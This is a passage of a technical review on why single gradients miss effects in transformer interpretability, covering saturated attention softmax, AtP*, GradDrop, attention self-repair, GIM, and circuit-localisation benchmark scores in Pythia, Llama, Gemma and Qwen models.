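|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | −0.462 | −0.393 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.881 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.982 | −0.964 | −0.141 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.9997 | −0.999 | −0.005 |

The estimate is fairly close when attention is split between the positions. At 8, it is about 186 times too small, so ranking keys by gradient would put this one far down the list.

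### Missed keys and queries in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues looked for such cases in 2024, in open models from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one prompt, the city is Barcelona and the model has to supply the country. The altered version replaces Barcelona with Beijing. In another, Michael and Jessica went to a bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, and the expected answer is "Jessica". In the altered version, Ashley gives the drink. They also used two unrelated passages of ordinary text, 120 variations on the Michael and Jessica sentence, and prompts where the next word should be "a" or "an".

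For the city prompt, they patched every query, key, value and head output in the 12-billion-parameter model separately at each position, and compared the ranking of true effects with the ranking from attribution patching. Many components with large effects, especially keys and queries, were false negatives, with very low estimates. For many of these keys and queries, patching changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if the softmax had been saturated. This is good evidence for the explanation, though a large change in weight doesn't prove that the starting weight was on a plateau. A correction aimed only at the softmax removed many of the false negatives, which is stronger evidence.

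### Recomputing the softmax

The correction is part of AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. It leaves the gradients of the attention weights alone and replaces only the step that goes through the softmax. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the keys, the attention weights s and their gradients g.
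3. Combine each saved query with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get the patched weights s′.
4. Estimate the effect as Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ)gₖ.

With scores of 8 and 0, this procedure uses the true change of −0.999 instead of −0.005. The estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly to the attention weights, but otherwise it can still be wrong, because AtP\* recomputes only one softmax and relies on the gradient for everything after it. For instance, the log-probability that Kramár and colleagues used as their output score can also saturate.

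Keys are harder to handle because every later position compares its own query with the same key. Recomputing a full list of weights for every pair of key and query would take an amount of work that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score leaves all the other weights in the same proportions. If patching the key at position t changes its score by Δaₜ for some query, the new weight is

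s′ₜ = σ(log(sₜ/(1 − sₜ)) + Δaₜ),

and the estimated effect through that query simplifies to (s′ₜ − sₜ)(gₜ − ḡ). Adding this up over the queries gives the estimate for the key. The work now grows only with the square of the length, as it does in ordinary attention. Correcting all the keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

This estimate has the same second factor as the gradient. Recomputing the softmax therefore fixes only the first cause of a vanishing gradient, a weight on the flat part of the sigmoid. A key still gets a score of zero when the other attended positions have the same effect on the output. That zero is correct by the standard Kramár and colleagues use, the effect of patching one component.

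### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

Besides saturated attention, cancellation causes some of the false negatives they found. A component can affect the output directly and also by changing what later layers do, and these two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total falls to 0.1. A 10% error in one part therefore makes the total ten times too small, even if no unit is saturated.

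AtP\* addresses this with a second correction, GradDrop. It sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes all the estimates, and repeats this for every layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a model with 21 layers where the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 19 gives 0.1. The final estimate is 11.9/20, or about 0.6, much closer to the true total of 1. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the added computation.

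To check the explanation, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that GradDrop had helped most. Two of the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, so these two neurons fit the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its problem may have been cancellation between different indirect routes, or something else.

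Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop is less useful when averaging over many prompts. For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using both GradDrop and the softmax correction. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They measure each neuron's value after its activation function, so a flat part of that function doesn't shrink the estimate of the neuron's effect.

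They also propose a way to estimate how large any remaining false negative could be. They patch random sets of components and compare the average effect of sets that include a given component with the average effect of sets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the size of a false negative, for example at 99% confidence. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. If two keys are redundant and each set includes only a small fraction of the components, few sets will contain both keys, so neither will appear to matter much.

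### Several positions with the same information

Edin and colleagues call this redundancy attention self-repair. Their example has three positions with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other position, where the value is also 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the attention to the third position and lowers the output to 0. Like the capped sum, the output acts as a logical OR of the first two scores, and the score gradients are zero.

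The gradients of the attention weights are not zero, since a small rise in the first weight alone would increase the output. But raising the first score both raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, and the two effects on the output cancel. This can happen even in a head that divides its attention evenly, because no weight needs to be near 1.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and Edin and colleagues prove a version of the result that allows for this. They assume that g is the same at every position whose weight is above a small threshold ε. The score gradient at each of those positions is then at most the position's weight times ε times the sum of the differences in g between it and the remaining positions. So if the positions that receive nearly all the attention have the same effect on the output, their score gradients are close to zero. In practice their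 effects are similar rather than identical, so the gradients are small but not zero.

Changing the weights in the example to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 lets us compare one key with a query. A key affects only the score at its own position, while a query affects all the scores.

| Scores that fall by 10 | Actual change in output | Estimate from gradient | Estimate with recomputed softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
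| First only | −0.010 | −0.050 | −0.010 |
| First and second | −0.986 | −0.099 | −0.986 |

Patching the key at the first position has a small effect, which the gradient overestimates. Patching the query so that it no longer matches either of the first two keys lowers both scores, and the gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of ten. Redundant positions can therefore cause the gradient to miss a query that has a large effect even when patched alone. AtP\* corrects this error by recomputing all the attention weights for each query. It doesn't detect that the two keys matter jointly, because it patches each key separately.

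### How often self-repair occurs

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs came from six data sets of questions, claims, reviews and social media posts. They found cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. Each case is one list of attention weights, from one head at one position, that meets three conditions:

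- At least one weight in the list is among the top 1% in importance, which they measure as gⱼ × sⱼ.
- At least two weights in the list are above 0.01.
- Across the positions with weights above 0.01, the standard deviation of g divided by its mean is below 0.1.

These thresholds are arbitrary, and Edin and colleagues say they use them only to get a set of cases to count and plot. The printed procedure also compares the last ratio with 0.1 without taking its absolute value, so a list with a negative mean would pass that test however much g varied. The totals are also less striking given the number of lists. Each head in each layer has a separate list for every token, and inputs in FEVER, one of the data sets, average 336 tokens.

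Low variation in g doesn't guarantee that the positions matter jointly, either. If g is the same at every position, including those with negligible weights, the output doesn't depend on where the head attends, and removing all the important scores would change nothing. The three conditions don't exclude this, so Edin and colleagues tested the cases they had found by removing the two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, which is much better evidence of self-repair than the count.

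### Flattening the weights on the backward pass

Their remedy, a temperature-adjusted softmax gradient, changes only the backward pass, so the model's prediction stays the same. They divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recompute the softmax, and use the resulting weights in place of the real ones when they compute the softmax's gradients. A temperature above 1 makes large weights smaller and small weights larger.

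At a temperature of 2, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third position has a different value from the first two, so its larger weight makes the differences in g contribute more to the sum. The new weights raise the gradient of the first score from 0.005 to 0.031. When both scores fall by 10, the estimated change in the output becomes −0.62, much closer to the actual −0.986 than the plain gradient's −0.099. When only the first score falls, the estimate is −0.31, about 30 times too large. The method exaggerates the effect of lowering one score because it is meant to approximate the effect of lowering both.

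Flattening also helps when one position dominates. With scores of 8 and 0, a temperature of 2 makes the slope in the formula about 53 times larger. But a very high temperature makes all the weights nearly equal, which discards information about where the head attended. Edin and colleagues report that high temperatures make the attributions worse, and that the best setting differs between models and data sets. They developed the method by trial and error, choosing techniques that came close to the effect of removing several scores together. They chose a temperature of 2 based on results for one small Gemma model on two of the six data sets.

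### What the temperature fix adds

Edin and colleagues combine the temperature adjustment with two other changes to backpropagation in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). These two also correct for interactions between components.

Layer normalisation divides a model's internal state by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the state smaller, so the remaining components are divided by a smaller number and end up larger, which partly compensates for the loss. GIM treats the divisor as a constant, which removes this compensation from the gradient.

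The other concerns multiplication, where gradient × input can count the same contribution twice, as happened in Mamba models. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360. GIM halves the gradient at such multiplications.

To find out how much each change contributes, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time and scored the resulting attributions for input tokens. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with a blank and measured how far the output fell on average, as a share of its original value. Higher is better. Averaged over the six data sets, the scores are:

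| Model | All three changes | Without temperature | Without fixed divisor | Without halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Removing the temperature adjustment usually worsens the score much less than removing the fixed divisor or the halving. Qwen-2.5 3B is an exception, since its score improves without the fixed divisor. A second test replaces the lowest-ranked tokens first, and lower scores are better. The average score in this test is 0.29 for the full method, 0.32 without the temperature adjustment, 0.56 without the fixed divisor and 0.60 without halving.

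On its own, the temperature adjustment doesn't help on average. Adding it to ordinary gradients changes the score on the first test from 0.38 to 0.37, whereas halving the gradients at multiplications raises it to 0.49. The three changes work far better together than separately, as Edin and colleagues stress, but leaving the temperature adjustment out of the full method reduces performance only slightly. This suggests that attention self-repair is not the main reason ordinary gradients rank input tokens badly in these models.

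Input tokens are a lenient test for this problem, however, because a token also affects the output through its values. The values keep their gradients, so the token can rank highly even if its key has a gradient of zero. This doesn't help someone who wants to know which components direct a head's attention. Edin and colleagues chose input tokens because the test takes less computation, and they expect the improvements to carry over to internal components. Repeating the study on keys and queries alone would show whether the temperature matters more there.

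### Joint effects and single effects

The temperature adjustment is useful only if the researcher wants to know the joint effect. According to Edin and colleagues, an estimate should describe the joint effect if a change to the model would alter several interacting attention scores, and the single effect if it would alter only one. For a component in an early layer, it is hard to tell which case applies, because the number of routes from it to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. They call their solution naive because it assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores.

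For a key at a single position, the assumption is often wrong. In the three-position example, patching one of the redundant keys changes only one score, so an estimate of −0.31 is a false positive if it is used to predict the effect of that patch. For an early component that contributes to both keys, the joint estimate is more appropriate. AtP\* and GIM can therefore give different estimates for the same key even when both are calculated correctly.

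### Changes that reopen a closed head

An attention weight near 0 lies on the other flat part of the sigmoid. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). For example, a weight of 0.0003 reaches one half only after its score rises by about 8. Smaller changes leave the weight small, and the gradient at the starting point gives almost no indication of what a larger change would do.

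Some patching methods learn which part of an internal state to patch. Ordinary patching can copy the model's whole state at one position from the altered prompt. A learned method copies only the part of that state that lies along a single direction, which is trained so that the patch produces the desired answer. This often changes the output more than copying the whole state does.

Attention is part of the explanation. Suppose Δ is the difference between the two states and a is the gradient of the attention score with respect to the state. To first order, copying the whole state changes the score by a · Δ, while copying only the part along a unit vector d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ). If Δ = (4, 0) and a = (0, 4), the first expression is 0, because the score doesn't depend on the part of the state that changed. If d points halfway between the two vectors, the second expression is 8. An increase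 of 8 in the score raises an attention weight of 0.0003 to about one half, while copying the whole state leaves the weight unchanged.

When a learned direction has a large effect at a position where the gradient is close to zero, the gradient is not necessarily a false negative that missed something the model uses. The example shows that the learned patch may have created the effect by opening a route that the real change in input leaves closed. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place.

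They tested this in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region. Holding the attention weights at their original values reduced the excess effect of the learned directions over that of the whole state by 58% in total. Attention therefore accounts for much of the excess, but their formula covers only the first layer that uses the patched state. In one worked example, attention rose mainly in a later layer. They also found that the formula predicts where attention matters no better than simple predictors do.

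Holding the attention weights fixed reduced the effect of copying the whole state by only 10% in total. In these models and tasks, most of the effect of a whole-state patch must therefore pass through the values and other routes that saturated attention doesn't block. A gradient that misses the effect of keys and queries can still give a reasonable estimate for such a patch, though it would be a poor guide to what determines where any one head attends.

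## Single gradients against path methods in current language models

Benchmarks of circuit localisation, also called circuit discovery, measure how much a researcher loses overall by using a single gradient. Individual keys and queries with vanishing gradients don't show this. The benchmarks rank a model's components by attribution and test whether the top-ranked ones are enough to reproduce a behaviour. Averaging gradients along a path usually improves the ranking, sometimes by a lot, but saturation seems to explain only part of the improvement.

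### How the benchmark scores a ranking

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses four open models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each example pairs an original prompt with an altered one that has a different answer.

The test keeps the highest-ranked components unchanged, replaces the rest with their values from the altered prompt, and measures the logit of the original answer minus that of the altered one. On the benchmark's scale, the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced scores 0. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of these scores across ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them.

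Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this score can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components favouring the wrong answer can beat the full model, and that it depends mostly on large circuits. The formula gives the result at half of all components a weight of 0.4, and all the results at 1% or less a combined weight of about 0.014. Even a useless ranking gets about 0.25, because the curve must rise to 1 once every component is included.

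### Connections between components

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to the connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output between the original prompt and a second prompt by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input, computed at the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG to address zero gradients by averaging that gradient over blends of the two prompts.

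Edin and colleagues compare these methods with GIM. The average covers eleven combinations of model and task, and "names" is the Michael and Jessica task:

| Method | Average CPR | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Gemma-2 2B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Single gradient | 0.93 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
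| Path through the inputs | 1.56 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Path through internal activations | 1.30 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 1.09 | 1.65 |

The path through the inputs beats the single gradient on all eleven combinations, but the gain ranges from 0.05 to 1.91. On names with Qwen-2.5, the single gradient is no better than a random ranking. The path through internal activations does worse than the single gradient on four of the eleven combinations.

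GIM has the highest score in every column, although it takes gradients only at the original prompt. A method can therefore recover what a single gradient loses without using a path. On a second measure, which compares circuits with the full model's behaviour and ranks components by absolute attribution, GIM performs only about as well as the path method. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, since CPR uses the signs of the attributions.

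### Agreement and arithmetic

The size of the loss also depends on what counts as a component. Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks (addition, and calculations with months, weekdays and hours). In one version, the components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. In another, each neuron at each token is a separate component.

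They also use a second score, compactness, because CPR gives small circuits so little weight. Compactness is the share of examples on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count much more. The table gives the range over each group of four tasks:

| Components and score | Method | Agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, CPR | Gradient × input | 1.10–1.26 | 0.14 |
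| | Integrated gradients | 1.10–1.27 | 0.91–1.20 |
| | Random ranking | 0.21–0.23 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Neurons, CPR | Gradient × input | 1.51–1.92 | 1.00–1.60 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1.60–1.94 | 0.99–1.41 |
| Neurons, compactness | Gradient × input | 0.59–0.63 | 0.27–0.38 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.66–0.69 | 0.49–0.55 |

With heads and blocks, a single gradient does almost as well as integrated gradients on agreement but worse than random on all four arithmetic tasks. With neurons, its CPR on arithmetic is as good as that of integrated gradients, but by the compactness scores it is still worse at finding small circuits.

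One badly ranked component could produce a collapse like this. If arithmetic can't work without a particular MLP block, and the gradient ranks that block near the bottom, every circuit fails until it includes almost every component. Arora and colleagues find that the gradient methods that perform poorly on the benchmark disagree with their own method about MLP blocks but not about attention heads, which fits this explanation. Dividing the block into neurons limits the damage, because no single ranking error removes the whole block.

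The neuron results also make a vanished gradient a less likely cause of the collapse. A near-zero gradient at a block's output would give all its neurons near-zero scores, because the output is a weighted sum of their values. The block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and large positive and negative scores can add up to a misleading total even when many are useful individually. This evidence is indirect because the two versions of the test replace different things.

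### How far path methods are from the best ranking

Matryoshka Attribution scores well above the path methods. It learns its ranking of components instead of computing it from a formula. At each training step, it chooses a circuit size at random, partly replaces the components outside the circuit, and adjusts every component's score by gradient descent to favour the right answer. On the benchmark's validation examples, with heads and blocks as components, it reaches an average CPR of 2.06, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients and 0.46 for gradient × input. With connections as components, it scores 6.59, compared with 1.56 for the path method.

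These scores make the learned method look somewhat better than it is, because it trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures. Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after the first training step are integrated gradients with a weight of 6t(1 − t) along the path, apart from a constant shift and small terms. The weight is zero at both ends, so the gradient at the original prompt contributes nothing. A version without learning scores 1.33, about the same as ordinary integrated gradients, so nearly all of the learned method's improvement over integrated gradients comes from training.

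### Attribution to input tokens

When the components are input tokens, a path can make the attributions either better or much worse. Edin and colleagues measured this with comprehensiveness, the score they also used to compare GIM's three changes: how far the output falls when blanks replace the highest-ranked tokens. The table gives their results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the averages over all six of their data sets:

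| Model | BoolQ, gradient × input | BoolQ, integrated gradients | Average, gradient × input | Average, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
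| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Integrating gradients along a path greatly improves the scores for both Gemma models. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, however, integrated gradients scores between 0 and 0.03 on five of the six data sets, while gradient × input scores between 0.27 and 0.49. Too few integration steps or an unsuitable baseline could explain this failure, but saturation at the actual input can't, because it would harm gradient × input and leave integrated gradients intact. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output would help distinguish too few steps from a poor baseline, since the totals can still match when the baseline is poor.

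Comprehensiveness has no random control, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.09 is better than chance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) adds such a control. It keeps the 20% of a text's tokens that an explanation ranks highest, deletes or replaces the rest, and counts how often this preserves the model's prediction better than keeping 50 random sets of the same size. The paper tests explanations based on attention weights and on gradients, using seven language models and four English data sets.

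When they deleted the other tokens, the explanation beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 cases. By their published figures, 14 of those 18 cases used gradients, which is half of all the gradient cases. In a film review, for example, the gradient picked out "a" and "movie", while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Basu and Chakraborty report that the gradient tends to give its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Saturation makes scores too low rather than too high, as they are here, but a saturated gradient on the important words could add to the problem.

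The results also depend on what happens to the tokens outside the top 20%. For Llama-3.2 on a data set of logical inferences, attention beat 86% of the random sets when the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% when words from other examples replaced them. Basu and Chakraborty didn't test path methods, so their results don't show which method is better on BoolQ, but the results suggest treating small differences in comprehensiveness with caution.

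### Is saturation the reason paths help?

A path method can rank inputs more accurately than a single gradient even when the function hasn't saturated. Consider F = x₁³ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Gradient × input gives 3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, but setting each to its baseline separately lowers the output by 1 and 2. Integrated gradients gives the correct 1 and 2. The gradient overstates the effect of x₁ because the curve for x₁ is steepest at the input, whereas saturation makes the gradient understate an input's effect.

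In language models, the double counting at multiplications has the same effect. Double counting at three successive multiplications can make the score eight times too large. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM's halving is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

Arora and colleagues' tables make it possible to separate some of these causes. The results below are CPR scores on the validation examples, with heads and blocks as components. RelP+QK and AttnLRP are layer-wise relevance propagation methods, but like GIM they can be run as modified backpropagation on the original prompt alone.

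| Method | Average | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Addition, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| RelP+QK: fixed divisor in normalisation, special rules inside MLP blocks | 0.85 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| AttnLRP: the same, and halving in attention | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| GIM: fixed divisor, halving, softmax temperature | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
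| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.19 |

For Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, halving the gradient inside attention accounts for nearly all of the recovery once the other changes are in place. This suggests that gradient × input failed there because it overstated some effects, not because their gradients vanished. Halving also weakens every route that passes through many attention layers, so it may suppress erratic gradients as well as correct double counting.

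GPT-2 recovers without the halving, and here saturation is a plausible cause. A component that makes up most of the model's internal state also increases the divisor in layer normalisation. In a simplified case, the component contributes x, everything else contributes 1 in another direction, and the normalised value is x/√(x² + 1). At x = 10, removing the component lowers this value from 0.995 to 0. Gradient × input gives only 0.01 because the curve is nearly flat there, but treating the divisor as a constant gives the correct 0.995. A fixed divisor can therefore correct real saturation that doesn't involve a softmax.

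There is less sign that the attention softmax matters on this benchmark. GIM was designed partly to correct the softmax's gradient, but AttnLRP leaves that gradient alone and scores just as well. The two methods are also nearly equal on input tokens, where both average a comprehensiveness of 0.69 over the five Llama and Qwen models and six data sets. But heads, blocks and tokens can all keep a gradient when a key or query loses its own. Connections are a harder test because they can end at a head's queries or keys, and GIM is well ahead of the path method on them. Repeating that comparison with and without GIM's temperature adjustment would show whether the softmax explains GIM's lead.

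### Number of gradients, or where they are taken

Averaging several gradients also reduces noise, so a path method might do better only because it uses more of them. Expected gradients controls for this by taking one gradient per example, at a random point between the altered and original prompts, and averaging the results over all the examples. It needs as many backward passes as gradient × input, but its average CPR is 1.31, compared with 0.46 for gradient × input, so the improvement comes from where it takes the gradients. For a researcher who already averages over many prompts, this removes most of the shortfall with almost no extra computation.

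However, the number of steps matters for integrated gradients. On names with Qwen-2.5, five steps do no better than a useless ranking, while ten steps score 1.37. The five-step version takes one of its gradients at the original prompt. If that gradient were close to zero, it would add almost nothing, and the other four would decide the ranking. But a large gradient with the wrong sign could outweigh the other four. For example, if a component's gradient is −6 at the original prompt and 1 everywhere else on the path, the average is −0.4 with five steps and 0.3 with ten. Five points could also miss an abrupt change in the output, as happened in Hao's LSTMs, so this result alone doesn't rule out saturation.

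The usual formula for internal components also only approximates integrated gradients. It multiplies a component's total change by its average gradient, whereas the exact version multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step. Arora and colleagues find that the two rankings agree closely, with average scores of 0.82 and 0.83 at five steps, so the approximation probably doesn't explain the failures.

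### Paths that do better than real patching

Real activation patching of each connection gives another way to test the explanation, because its scores contain no error from using a gradient. Edin and colleagues list its CPR for three combinations of model and task:

| | Single gradient | Path through the inputs | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.21 |
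| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 |

For GPT-2, the path method recovers about 60% of the difference between the single gradient and real patching, which is consistent with its main benefit being a better estimate of each connection's effect. With Qwen-2.5, the path method does better than real patching, which the gradient is meant to estimate. On multiple choice, real patching is no better than the single gradient, so more accurate estimates of individual connections' effects can't explain the path method's advantage.

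Redundancy could explain the path's advantage. As in the capped sum, patching one of two redundant components has no effect, while a path can give credit to both. A circuit needs at least one of them, and a method that scores both at zero may leave out both. This would still be saturation, but a kind that patching one component at a time can't detect. The advantage could also come from other interactions between components, and CPR can't distinguish these explanations.

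To test for saturation directly, researchers could record each component's gradient at the original prompt, its average gradient along the path, and the output at every step. A small gradient at the original prompt with a much larger average would indicate saturation, especially if the output had levelled off. A large gradient with the wrong sign would indicate a different problem. Integrated gradients already computes most of these numbers, so researchers could publish them alongside the benchmark scores. Among the studies of language models discussed so far, Kramár and colleagues' recomputation of the attention softmax in Pythia comes closest to such a test.
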